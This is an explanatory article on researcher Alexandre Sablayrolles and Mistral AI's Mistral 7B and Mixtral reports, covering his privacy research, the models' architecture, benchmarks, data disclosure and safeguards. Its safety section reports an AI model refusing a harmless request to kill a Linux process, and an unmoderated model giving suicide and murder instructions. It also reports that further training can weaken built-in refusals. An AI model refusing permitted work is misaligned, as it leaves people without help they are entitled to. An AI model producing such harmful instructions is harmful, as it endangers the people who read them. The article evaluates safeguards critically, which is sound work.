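# Alexandre Sablayrolles at Mistral AI: Mistral 7B, Mixtral and the open-weight releases

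## Sablayrolles's path to Mistral AI and his part in its reports

Alexandre Sablayrolles is a machine-learning researcher and a co-author of the first two technical reports from Mistral AI, a French company that builds large language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) described a model with seven billion parameters. A few months later, *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) described a larger one, Mixtral 8x7B. Before Mistral, Sablayrolles worked at Facebook AI Research, mostly on the privacy of training data. He studied how to determine what data a model was trained on and how to keep the model from revealing it.

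Mistral released both models with open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a network adjusts during training and then uses to produce its output. A developer can release a model's weights with or without the training data and code. The Mixtral report uses the term "open weights" in its introduction, but its conclusion ranks the model among "open-source models". This usage is looser, since many people reserve "open source" for releases that include more than the weights. Both models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, modification and redistribution.

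Mistral published a base model and an instruct model in both releases. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may continue a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. An instruct model is a base model trained further on examples of requests and good replies so that it follows instructions.

### Research on privacy and data tracing

According to Inria's *Activity Report 2019* (2019), Sablayrolles began his doctorate in 2017 on a CIFRE grant, a French arrangement in which a company employs a doctoral student and shares the supervision with a public laboratory. Facebook, now Meta, employed him, and the laboratory was Thoth, a computer-vision team in Grenoble that is part of Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. Cordelia Schmid supervised him at Inria, and Hervé Jégou and Matthijs Douze at Facebook AI Research. Some of his first papers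 were on similarity search, the problem of finding the items in a very large collection that are closest to a given one.

He soon turned to what a network retains of its training data. In 2019 he and four co-authors presented a paper on membership inference, the task of deciding whether a particular example was in a model's training set. In their setup, a coin toss decides whether each example goes into the training set. The attacker sees the example and the trained parameters, and estimates the probability that the example was included. Given a few assumptions about how the parameters are distributed, the best possible attack depends only on the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example. A white-box attacker, who can inspect every parameter, therefore does no better than a black-box attacker, who sees only the loss.

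That optimal attack requires too much computation to be practical. Sablayrolles and his co-authors derived approximations to it and showed that existing methods were coarser approximations of the same attack. Inria reports that their versions outperformed the state of the art on models ranging from simple logistic regression to ResNet-101, a deep image classifier.

The paper concerns attacks in general, but its result matters for open weights. Anyone who downloads a language model can compute its loss on any text and run such a test, whereas a company that sells only the model's finished answers over the internet can keep the loss to itself. If the paper's assumptions hold, the loss is the only useful thing the attacker gains from the download for this purpose.

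In 2020 Sablayrolles, Douze, Schmid and Jégou proposed radioactive data, a method that helps data owners detect whether a model was trained on their dataset. The owner alters the dataset before releasing it, so that a model trained on it carries a detectable mark. Membership inference relies instead on the traces that training happens to leave. Radioactive data helps only if the owner marks the dataset before anybody copies it.

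Differential privacy works in the other direction and limits what any membership test can find. The definition compares training on a dataset D with training on a dataset D′ that differs from it by one example. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, the procedure produces much the same model with or without any one person's example, so an attacker can infer little about that example. Sablayrolles co-wrote the 2021 paper on Opacus, a library for this kind of training in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. Opacus limits each example's influence on every training step and adds random noise to the total before the model updates its parameters. The noise protects the data but usually makes the model less accurate.

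Privacy remained his main subject until he changed employers. His entry in the bibliographic database CSAuthors lists eleven papers from 2022 and 2023. Judging by their titles, nine concern privacy, attacks on it, or watermarking. The other two are a paper on nearest-neighbour search and *Mistral 7B*. None of the privacy work appears in Mistral's first two reports, which do not mention differential privacy, membership inference or data marking.

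### Product-key memory

The earlier paper closest to Mixtral is not about privacy. ML Anthology's list of his conference papers, *Sablayrolles, Alexandre*, credits it to Guillaume Lample, Sablayrolles, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, Ludovic Denoyer and Jégou. Lample later co-founded Mistral.

A network with more parameters can store more, but an ordinary network uses every parameter to process every token, so adding parameters makes it slower. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) presents a layer that can add up to a billion parameters with only a slight increase in computation.

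The layer works as a lookup table. A small network turns the input into a query, which is a list of numbers. The layer compares the query with a large set of keys, selects the few that match best, and returns a weighted sum of only the values attached to those keys.

Finding the best keys is difficult because comparing the query with a million of them one by one would cancel out the reduction in computation. The layer therefore builds every key from two halves. It also splits the query in two, compares each half with its own list of half-keys, and keeps the k best from each list. Since the score of a full key is the sum of its two half-scores, the k best full keys must be among the k × k combinations of these. Two lists of 1,000 half-keys give a million full keys, but the layer makes only 2,000 comparisons and then a short final search. This returns the same keys as a full comparison. Sablayrolles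 had worked on closely related problems in his earlier research on similarity search.

Lample, Sablayrolles and their co-authors tested the layer in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on up to 30 billion words of text. A 12-layer model with one memory layer outperformed a 24-layer model without one and, once trained, ran twice as fast.

Mixtral serves the same purpose. Each of its layers contains eight blocks, called experts, and a router picks two for each token. The model stores 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token. Both designs use scores to select a few items out of many, then output a weighted sum of what those items return. Neither saves storage, since the machine must still hold all the parameters. Mixtral selects much larger units, because each expert is a complete feedforward block, itself a small network, while the memory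 retrieves single vectors.

The Mixtral report gives no evidence that its design derives from the product-key paper, which is not among its 35 references. For their routing method, Jiang and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on mixtures of experts by Noam Shazeer and others, which predates the product-key paper, and they compare their layer with GShard, a Google design from 2020. Lample and Sablayrolles, the only two people named on both the product-key paper and the Mixtral report, certainly knew the earlier idea, but whether it influenced Mixtral is guesswork.

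### The founding of Mistral AI

Lample, Arthur Mensch and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Lample and Mensch had been in the same class at École Polytechnique. According to the school's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023), the company had raised almost €500 million by December 2023, including a $385 million round announced on 10 December.

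Two of the three founders, Lacroix and Lample, came from Meta. According to the biography accompanying his talk *Exploring the Latency/Throughput & Cost Space for LLM Inference* (2023), Lacroix joined Facebook AI Research as an engineer in 2015, completed a thesis there between 2016 and 2019, and then worked with Lample until 2023. His doctoral years overlapped with Sablayrolles's at the same laboratory. The third founder, Mensch, wrote his thesis at Inria on machine learning for brain imaging. He joined DeepMind's Paris office in 2020 to work on language models, according to a biography from Slush, a start-up conference. Inria's list of publications from Thoth, Sablayrolles's old team, includes several papers that Mensch wrote with Julien Mairal, who led the team.

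Other early members of the company had similar connections. Pierre Stock, who co-wrote both Mistral reports, had published with Sablayrolles before, and the two had supervised the same doctoral student at Facebook AI Research. Thibaut Lavril, who also co-wrote both reports, had published a paper on robot navigation in 2022 with Lina Mezghani, a doctoral student in the Facebook–Inria partnership that had supported Sablayrolles.

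The date of his own move is less certain. He presumably joined between February 2023, when the company began, and October 2023, when its first report appeared with his name on it.

### What his authorship shows

Sablayrolles is listed second on both reports, so his is one of the few names readers regularly see when citations shorten the long author lists. For instance, the Mixtral report cites *Mistral 7B* with the first ten authors and "et al.", omitting Lacroix, a founder and the company's chief technical officer.

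Sablayrolles's position in the author lists doesn't indicate his share of the work, because both lists are in order of first name, from Albert Jiang to William El Sayed. Alexandre comes directly after Albert. Mensch, the chief executive, is third on one list and fourth on the other, while Lacroix is 17th of 18 and then 25th of 26. The first report puts Lucile Saulnier before Lélio Renard Lavaud, which suggests that the list was sorted by a program that ranks "é" after every unaccented letter. The second report reverses these two names.

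Neither report describes what each author did. The acknowledgements thank outsiders, including the cloud company CoreWeave for help with the computing for both models and the operators of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, for help with the first. The Mixtral report lists all 18 *Mistral 7B* authors and eight new ones, so comparing the lists doesn't show what Sablayrolles did either. He may have worked on the data, the architecture, the training code, the evaluation or several of these.

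His earlier papers are more informative here. Machine-learning researchers usually list the main contributor first, and he is first author of both the membership-inference paper and the radioactive-data paper, so it is reasonable to treat those as his own research programme. The Mistral reports are company documents that he signed with many others, and signing them did not amount to giving an opinion on whether Mistral should have published the weights.

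He has continued to appear on the company's papers. His page in the CSAuthors database, *Alexandre Sablayrolles*, lists the reports on Pixtral 12B (2024), a model that takes images as well as text; Magistral (June 2025), a model for step-by-step reasoning; and Voxtral (July 2025), which handles speech. His profile on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, also titled *Alexandre Sablayrolles*, lists Pixtral 12B and a newer paper on Ministral 3, a family of small models. The Magistral and Voxtral credits come only from CSAuthors. The Hugging Face profile gives no employer or job title, so the Ministral 3 paper is the most recent sign of his work with Mistral.

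## Mistral 7B and Mixtral: design, results and what was left out

Mistral 7B and Mixtral are both transformers with 32 layers. They represent each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which every layer updates in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward step then processes each token separately. Mistral 7B changes the attention step to save memory and time. Mixtral changes the feedforward step so that the model can store many more parameters than it uses for any one token.

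### Attention in Mistral 7B

In the attention step, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to get a score for each, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to sum the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the model stores them in the KV cache and reuses them for each new token. This saves a lot of computation, but the cache gets larger with every token, and a server needs a separate one for each conversation.

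Each layer of Mistral 7B has 32 query heads that run in parallel, each working with 128 numbers. In the original transformer, every query head has its own keys and values. Mistral 7B instead uses grouped-query attention, in which four query heads share each of its eight key-value heads.

The published dimensions are enough to work out the saving. For each token, the model stores one key and one value, in 32 layers, for eight heads, with 128 numbers each:

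2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers.

At 2 bytes per number, that is 131,072 bytes (128 KiB) per token, compared with 512 KiB if the model had 32 key-value heads. A text of 32,768 tokens therefore needs a cache of 4 GiB instead of 16 GiB.

The second change is sliding window attention. Each token attends to at most 4,096 tokens in the layer below. The model never uses older keys and values again, so it can overwrite them in a rolling buffer, a cache with a fixed number of slots W, here 4,096. The keys and values for position i go into slot i mod W, the remainder after dividing i by W. Position 5,000 goes into slot 904 and replaces the entry for position 904, which has just left the window. At 128 KiB per token, the cache stops growing at 512 MiB, an eighth of the 4 GiB that a text of 32,768 tokens would otherwise need.

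Jiang and colleagues give the same eightfold saving for 32,000 tokens, but they list the model's context length as only 8,192 tokens. At that length the full cache would take 1 GiB, so the window saves half, matching the figure in Mistral's launch post. The window also made attention twice as fast on sequences of 16,000 tokens.

The whole prompt is available in advance, so the model can fill the cache before it generates any text. It splits a long prompt into chunks the size of the window, and each chunk attends to itself and to what remains in the cache from the previous chunk.

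According to Jiang and colleagues, the rolling buffer does not affect the model's quality. This must be true, since the buffer deletes only entries that the window already excludes. But they report no comparison with an otherwise identical model that lacks the window, which would test whether the window itself makes the model worse.

*Mistral 7B* justifies its 4,096-token attention window by arguing that stacked layers extend its reach. A token in the second layer attends to 4,096 tokens, each of which has already gathered information from the 4,096 before it in the first layer. Information can therefore move back one window per layer, for a theoretical span of 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 tokens over 32 layers. In practice the reach is much shorter. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues mathematically that the effective reach stays on the order of one window, regardless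 of the number of layers. Information gets diluted at each step. Each layer also adds its result to what the token already carries instead of replacing it, so the influence of distant tokens decays exponentially.

Mistral soon dropped the sliding window. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* lists "No Sliding-Window Attention" among the changes from the first version, along with an increase in context length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Mixtral has no window either and attends to its full context of 32,768 tokens. It has the same number of heads as Mistral 7B, so its cache reaches 4 GiB at that length.

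### Mixtral's experts

In Mistral 7B, every token passes through the same feedforward block in a given layer, whereas Mixtral's router picks two of eight experts. If x is the token's list of numbers, the output of the layer is

y = Σᵢ Softmax(Top2(x·W_g))ᵢ · SwiGLUᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over the eight experts.

The router is the matrix W_g, which multiplies x to give eight scores, one per expert. Top2 keeps the two highest scores and sets the other six to minus infinity. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, with minus infinity becoming exactly zero. If the two highest scores were 2 and 1, the weights would be about 0.73 and 0.27. The layer runs only the two chosen experts and adds their outputs using these weights. Each expert is a SwiGLU feedforward block. Two of its matrices expand the 4,096 numbers in x to 14,336, and a third shrinks the result back to 4,096.

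These dimensions determine the model's size. One expert has 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 parameters, or about 176 million. The attention matrices of one layer have about 42 million. The model also has two tables for its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one to read tokens and one to predict them.

| Part of Mixtral | Parameters stored (billions) | Parameters used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 32 layers | 45.1 | 11.3 |
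| Attention, 32 layers | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Vocabulary tables | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 46.7 | 12.9 |

The routers add only about a million parameters. The totals match those in Mistral's launch post for Mixtral.

Mixtral 8x7B has about 46.7 billion parameters, rather than the 56 billion (eight times seven billion) that its name suggests, because it has eight copies of the feedforward blocks only. These blocks account for about 5.64 billion of Mistral 7B's parameters, so eight copies have 45.1 billion. The remaining 1.6 billion, mostly attention, appear once. The size of the file that Mistral put online is consistent with this total. Simon Willison (2023) reported on his weblog that the download was 87GB, and 46.7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each take up 87 GiB, while 56 billion would take up 104 GiB.

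In its launch post, Mistral promised that Mixtral would run at the speed and cost of a 12.9-billion-parameter model. Jiang and colleagues are more careful in the report, noting that memory use still depends on the total number of parameters, and that routing and loading several experts on one device both add time. They consider the design better suited to servers that process many requests together, where enough tokens reach each expert to make loading it worthwhile.

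Jiang and colleagues found no obvious sign that Mixtral's experts specialise by topic, with one handling mathematics and another biology, for example. They ran the model on parts of The Pile, a public collection of text, and counted how often the router chose each expert in the first, middle and last layers. The proportions were nearly the same for physics and mathematics papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems differed slightly, which they attributed to its artificial and narrow language.

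The router's choices seem to follow the form of the text more than its subject. For example, the router often sent the word "self" in Python code to one expert, and it always sent the tokens that indent code to the same experts. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. If the router chose at random, a token would have the same first-choice expert as the one before it 12.5% of the time. The rate was 14 to 15% in the first layer and 24 to 28% in the middle layer. If the experts are spread over several machines, a run of similar tokens can overload one of them.

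The analysis is small, and similar overall proportions could hide finer specialisation within a subject. But anyone can extend it, since it requires only the weights and some text.

Mistral's later models still use grouped-query attention. The small models in *Ministral 3* (2026) have 32 query heads and eight key-value heads, as Mistral 7B does, though the paper describes no sliding window or experts. Mistral's largest models still use mixture of experts, including Mistral Large 4, which has one trillion total parameters and 49 billion active parameters (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, October 2026).

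### Benchmark results

Mistral compared both models mainly with Llama 2, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023. It reran all the Llama tests itself so that every model was tested the same way. The table shows eight of the twelve tests for which both reports give separate scores. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, HumanEval tests programming, and MATH and GSM8K test mathematics.

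| Test (% correct) | Llama 2 13B, 2023 report | Mistral 7B, 2023 report | Llama 2 13B, 2024 report | Mistral 7B, 2024 report | Llama 2 70B, 2024 report | Mixtral, 2024 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 55.6 | 60.1 | 55.6 | 62.5 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| HellaSwag | 80.7 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 85.4 | 84.4 |
| WinoGrande | 72.9 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 80.4 | 77.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 29.0 | 28.8 | 16.7 | 23.2 | 25.4 | 30.6 |
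| TriviaQA | 69.6 | 69.9 | 64.0 | 62.5 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| HumanEval | 18.9 | 30.5 | 18.9 | 26.2 | 29.3 | 40.2 |
| MATH | 6.0 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 28.4 |
| GSM8K | 34.3 | 52.2 | 34.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 | 74.4 |

In the first report, Jiang and colleagues write that Mistral 7B outperforms Llama 2 13B, a model almost twice its size, on all metrics. Their table shows one exception, NaturalQuestions, where Llama leads by 0.2 points. Mistral 7B's lead on TriviaQA is similarly small, but it is far ahead in mathematics and programming. They estimate that it performs like a Llama 2 model more than three times its size on reasoning and comprehension, but like one only 1.9 times its size on knowledge. They attribute the lower figure to a small model having less room to store facts.

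Mistral 7B's scores on all twelve tests changed between the two reports. MMLU rose from 60.1% to 62.5%, while TriviaQA fell from 69.9% to 62.5%. Llama 2 13B's scores changed only on the two knowledge tests, so Mistral probably altered its procedure for those. Neither report explains the changes. Both list the same two departures from Meta's testing method, so those can't be the reason. The two models also swapped places on both knowledge tests, with Llama 2 13B ahead on TriviaQA and behind on NaturalQuestions in the newer report. A difference of a point or two in these tables therefore means little, but the gaps in mathematics and programming are too large for this to matter.

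In the abstract, Jiang and colleagues write that Mixtral outperforms or matches Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on all the benchmarks they ran. In the introduction they write "most benchmarks", which is accurate. Llama 2 70B leads on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TriviaQA, and Mixtral leads on the other nine of the twelve tests. Mixtral scores twice as high as Llama 2 70B on MATH, with about a fifth as many active parameters. It also does better in French, German, Spanish and Italian, scoring 70.9% against 64.3% on the French version of MMLU.

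GPT-3.5 appears in a shorter comparison with seven tests. Mixtral leads on five, most clearly on MBPP, a set of programming problems, with 60.7% against 52.2%. GPT-3.5 is slightly ahead on WinoGrande and on MT-Bench, which grades chat answers on a scale of ten (8.32 against 8.30). The shorter comparison uses different settings for some tests. Mixtral scores 58.4% on GSM8K there, against 74.4% in the longer comparison, mainly because the longer one takes the most common of eight answers to each problem. Llama 2 70B's score is lower by the same amount.

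On a website that showed two anonymous answers side by side, visitors preferred Mistral 7B Instruct to Llama 2 13B Chat 5,020 times to 4,143, or 55% of the time. In December 2023, Mixtral Instruct was rated 1,121 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where users vote in the same way. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that this was above Claude 2.1 and the best GPT-3.5 Turbo, both at 1,117, but a four-point lead implies winning only about 50.6% of votes. The ratings also imply that Mixtral would win about 56% of votes against Llama 2 70B Chat, at 1,077, and lose about two in three against GPT-4 Turbo, the leader at 1,243.

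Mixtral's near tie with GPT-3.5 was a notable result for an open-weight model at the end of 2023, but it is modest now. The smallest model in *Ministral 3*, with three billion parameters, scores 70.7% on MMLU, level with Mixtral.

### What Mistral disclosed

Mistral published the two models' weights, architecture and code for running them under a permissive licence, which is enough to run and modify the models but not to train them again. Jiang and colleagues do not describe the sources, languages, filtering or size of the data used to train the Mistral 7B base model. They say the instruct model used public datasets from Hugging Face, but do not name them. For Mixtral, Mistral wrote in its launch post only that the data came "from the open Web", and in the report that it had increased the share of multilingual text, without giving the proportions.

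Neither report states how much computation training took. A common rule of thumb estimates it at six operations per active parameter per training token. The parameter counts are public, but outsiders can't calculate the total without the token counts, which are not.

These gaps make the results harder to interpret. Grouped-query attention and the sliding window make a model cheaper to run, but neither is an obvious reason for it to beat one almost twice its size. Better data, or more of it, is a likelier explanation. In the conclusion of the first report, Jiang and colleagues argue that developers have focused too much on the cost of training and too little on the cost of running the finished model. This also suggests more data, since following that advice would mean training a small model on more text than would be economical if only the training cost mattered. They don't say whether Mistral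 did this or how much text it used.

Outsiders also can't rule out that test questions were in the training data, which would inflate the scores. New questions written after a model's release avoid this problem, so Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index about a later Mistral release, went a little too far in arguing that a true evaluation of performance is impossible without documented data. Membership tests of the kind Sablayrolles studied could also help determine whether a particular text was in the training data, but they can't reconstruct the dataset.

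The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 disclosure items. For the May 2024 edition, Stanford CRFM (2024) asked 19 companies to submit reports about themselves, and 14 agreed. Mistral scored 55, slightly below the average of 58. In the latest edition, from December 2025, it scored 18 while the average fell to 40, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

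The two scores are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the items and made several of them stricter. Mistral also submitted no report this time, so the researchers collected the information themselves. The new score is for Mistral Medium 3, not Mistral 7B or Mixtral. It includes no points for basic facts such as size and architecture, which Mistral had published for both earlier models.

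Little seems to have changed on training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company zero on all 20 items about data and on all five about computing power and hardware. It quotes a Mistral help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The page applies this to Mistral's open models as well as its commercial ones. Mistral has since relaxed the policy on one point, as *Ministral 3* gives the amount of training text, between one and three trillion tokens.

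Most developers of open-weight models also keep their data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. By contrast, IBM, which also releases open weights, scored 95 in the 2025 index, and Stanford HAI found it was the only company to describe its data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it.

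## Safety measures in the reports and what replaced them

Mistral released its first model with almost no safeguards. In its launch post of 27 September 2023, the company called Mistral 7B Instruct a quick demonstration that developers could easily fine-tune the base model, and said it "does not have any moderation mechanism." Mistral hoped to work with the community on guardrails, measures that stop a model from giving certain outputs.

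### Criticism of the first release

Mistral seems to have added this warning only after the AI safety researcher Paul Röttger posted about the model's answers on Twitter, according to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, which relied on an archived copy of the page. In the 178 questions and answers Röttger compiled, and in 404 Media's own tests, the model described the benefits of ethnic cleansing and gave instructions for suicide and murder.

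The model refused some requests. When asked how to beat one's wife, it declined and suggested a therapist, but it answered a similar question about attacking a stranger. Mistral had added no moderation of its own, so the refusals presumably came from the public datasets Mistral used to tune the model.

Röttger objected mainly to the lack of disclosure, telling 404 Media that "safety was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms". He argued that if Mistral meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start, especially since it was presenting the model as an alternative to Llama 2, which Meta had designed with safety in mind. Mistral had also distributed the weights as a torrent, which users pass on to one another, so it could not withdraw or correct them.

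Mistral did not immediately reply to 404 Media, but its chief executive, Mensch, responded to the criticism at a conference on 4 October. "It was not a mistake," he said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He compared the company's models to a programming language, which people can use to write both useful software and malware. He thought the best approach was to build a model that can answer anything and then tell it what not to answer. In his view, whoever built an application on the model was responsible for safety, while companies like Mistral should supply the tools.

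The report on Mistral 7B followed on 10 October. Its section on guardrails describes two such tools, a system prompt and a way to use the model as a moderator. This fits the division of labour that Mensch had described, but the timing alone doesn't show that the criticism led to the section.

### The optional system prompt

A system prompt is text placed before a conversation to steer how the model answers. The one in the report is 26 words long and begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth." Its other instructions are to be useful, avoid harmful or prejudiced content, and promote fairness. Developers can choose whether to include it.

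Jiang and colleagues gave Mistral 7B Instruct 175 unsafe prompts with this system prompt, and the model declined all of them. They don't report how many it declined without it, so the result doesn't show how much difference the system prompt made.

A perfect score on 175 prompts also leaves room for failures. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, the chance that it declines 175 in a row is

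(1 − p)^175.

At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.7%, or 170 harmful answers for every 10,000 prompts. This limit holds only for prompts like those in the test, and the report does not include the test prompts.

The origin of the prompts is also unclear. On its documentation page *Safe Prompt*, Mistral AI thanks "the community" for the prompts it used to test the same system prompt. The report's 175 prompts are close to Röttger's 178, but Mistral doesn't say whether they came from his list. In the documentation, Mistral once offered the model's unsafe answers "on demand". A Hugging Face user, Quetzalcoatl-homotopy, asked for samples in the thread *On-demand answers available*, which shows no reply.

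An independent test gave a worse result. In *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, Vidgen, Scherrer, Röttger and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 prompts that almost any model should refuse, covering suicide, violence, illegal items, fraud and child abuse. Without a system prompt, Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to 49% of them (46% elsewhere in the paper). Mistral's system prompt reduced this to 10%, still far above the earlier 1.7%. The two sets of prompts may differ in difficulty, and Vidgen and colleagues may have weakened the system prompt's effect by inserting it as labelled plain text, as they did for every model.

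In tests on Mistral's model and 14 others, Mistral's wording reduced unsafe answers from 25% to 16% overall, although one model, Dolly v2, did slightly worse with it. Llama 2 13B gave no unsafe answers with or without it, so a developer could already build refusals into an open-weight model in 2023.

Safety prompts can make a model less useful. On the ten-point chat test MT-Bench, Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.84 without a system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's safety prompt and 6.38 with the one Meta wrote for Llama 2. Each score is an average over ten runs, which varied by only 0.05 to 0.07, so the differences are probably real. Mistral's prompt lowered the score a little over half as much as Meta's did. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many of the 175 unsafe prompts the model declined with Meta's prompt, so the two can be compared on usefulness but not on safety.

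The paper "Mistral 7B" illustrates needless refusals with the question "How to kill a linux process", which is about stopping a program. With Mistral's system prompt, Mistral 7B Instruct named the right command and advised some caution. Llama 2 13B Chat, with Meta's system prompt, refused on the grounds that it was unethical to harm or terminate processes. Without system prompts, both models answered correctly.

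This kind of mistake is called over-refusal. One question can't show how often it happens, and this comparison changes both the model and the system prompt. In *XSTest* (2023), a test suite for over-refusal, Röttger and his co-authors attribute the problem to models being too sensitive to particular words. They found that system prompts can change a model's behaviour a lot, but not consistently enough to guarantee safety without also causing needless refusals.

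### Self-moderation

The report's other tool, which Jiang and colleagues call self-reflection, uses Mistral 7B Instruct as a classifier. A developer gives it a user's prompt or a finished answer, and the model labels the text as acceptable or assigns it to one of three categories: illegal activities, hateful or violent content, and unqualified advice on matters such as law or medicine. The developer then decides which categories to block.

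They tested it on their own set of ordinary and adversarial prompts and reported a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 95.6%. Acceptable prompts count as the positives, so precision is the share of prompts the model passed that were acceptable, and recall is the share of acceptable prompts that it passed.

If the test had 1,000 acceptable and 1,000 harmful prompts, a recall of 95.6% would mean that the model passes 956 acceptable prompts and wrongly flags 44. Those 956 would be 99.4% of the roughly 962 prompts it passes, so about 6 harmful prompts would get through, and most of the model's mistakes would be on harmless prompts.

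This matters more in practice because most applications receive far more ordinary requests than harmful ones. The table applies the same error rates to 10,000 prompts, 1% of them harmful.

| Prompts | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Acceptable, flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful and 1,000 acceptable | 994 | 6 | 44 | 96% |
| 100 harmful and 9,900 acceptable | 99 | 1 | 436 | 19% |

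Only about one flag in five is now correct, although the classifier is as good as before. An application that blocks every flagged prompt would reject more than 4% of its ordinary requests to stop 99 harmful ones. That might be more acceptable in a children's homework helper than in a legal research service.

Vidgen and colleagues also tested Mistral's moderation prompt on the 3,000 answers they had collected from the 15 models. Human annotators had labelled 608 of these unsafe. The prompt correctly identified 75% of the unsafe answers but only 38% of the safe ones. Its accuracy was 45%, the lowest of the five filters they compared and well below the 80% that would have come from labelling every answer safe.

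This task was harder than Mistral's own test because every answer responded to a harmful request, and the filter had to identify which answers were safe. The requests themselves may have caused many of the false alarms. When Vidgen and colleagues gave the filter their 100 unsafe prompts without the answers, it flagged 89. They tested no harmless prompts, so this result can't be used to estimate how many acceptable prompts the filter would flag.

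### Bias tests for Mixtral

The Mixtral report has no section on guardrails. Instead, Jiang and colleagues tested the base model for social bias to find flaws that later tuning could correct. They used two public tests and compared the results with those of Llama 2 70B.

BBQ uses hand-written questions about nine characteristics, including age, disability, religion and nationality, to test whether a model relies on stereotypes. Mixtral answered 56.0% correctly, against 51.5% for Llama 2 70B. BOLD has 23,679 openings for a model to continue, and a program scores how positive each continuation is. A lower standard deviation in these scores means that the model writes about different groups in a more similar tone, which Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign of less bias.

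| BOLD domain | Llama 2 70B, average (standard deviation) | Mixtral, average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.293 (0.073) | 0.323 (0.045) |
| Profession | 0.218 (0.073) | 0.243 (0.087) |
| Religious ideology | 0.188 (0.133) | 0.144 (0.089) |
| Political ideology | 0.149 (0.140) | 0.186 (0.146) |
| Race | 0.232 (0.049) | 0.232 (0.052) |

On BOLD, Mixtral's average is higher in three domains, equal for race and lower for religion. Jiang and colleagues write in the caption that Mixtral has lower standard deviations, but this is true in only two of the five domains. In the main text they call the standard deviations similar, which is more accurate. In the introduction, they attribute the reduced bias to Mixtral Instruct, although the tests they describe used the base model.

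Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. In its launch post for Mixtral, Mistral said developers could prompt the model to ban some outputs, but warned that without such a prompt, "the model will just follow whatever instructions are given". It added that preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, could also provide moderation. Mistral had used this method on Mixtral Instruct, but to make the model follow instructions carefully.

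### From the system prompt to separate classifiers

Both tools from 2023 are separate from the weights. The system prompt is text, and self-moderation means running the model an extra time to check a prompt or an answer. Mistral can't stop anyone who runs a downloaded copy from omitting both. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to avoid, but further training can weaken them too, as Qi and others found in a 2023 study that Vidgen and colleagues cite.

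Mistral AI has more control over its API, which developers use to send requests to models on the company's own servers. There it offered the system prompt as an option called safe_prompt, which developers had to switch on. The company now advises developers to stop using this option and recommends a newer system based on a separate classifier.

Mistral AI released the first version of this classifier in November 2024 with its *Mistral Moderation API* (2024). Mistral trained it to sort text into nine categories, including sexual content, self-harm, personal information, and medical, legal and financial advice. It could also use the rest of a conversation to judge the latest message. According to Silicon Republic's *Mistral AI launches new API for content moderation* (2024), it was a fine-tuned version of Ministral 8B, one of the company's small models. Mistral was already using it in its chatbot,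 Le Chat. By then the company described "system level guardrails" as critical, so it still placed much of the protection around the model, as Mensch had proposed in 2023.

The current classifier, mistral-moderation-2603, has eleven categories. It separates dangerous content from criminal content, which the 2024 version combined, and adds a category for jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes Custom Guardrails, which let developers use the classifier by setting a threshold between 0 and 1 for each category. The service blocks any request that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones, the same trade-off as in the 2023 figures.

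Custom Guardrails check only what the user sends, so they miss harmful answers to ordinary-looking requests. A developer who also wants to check answers has to call the classifier separately.

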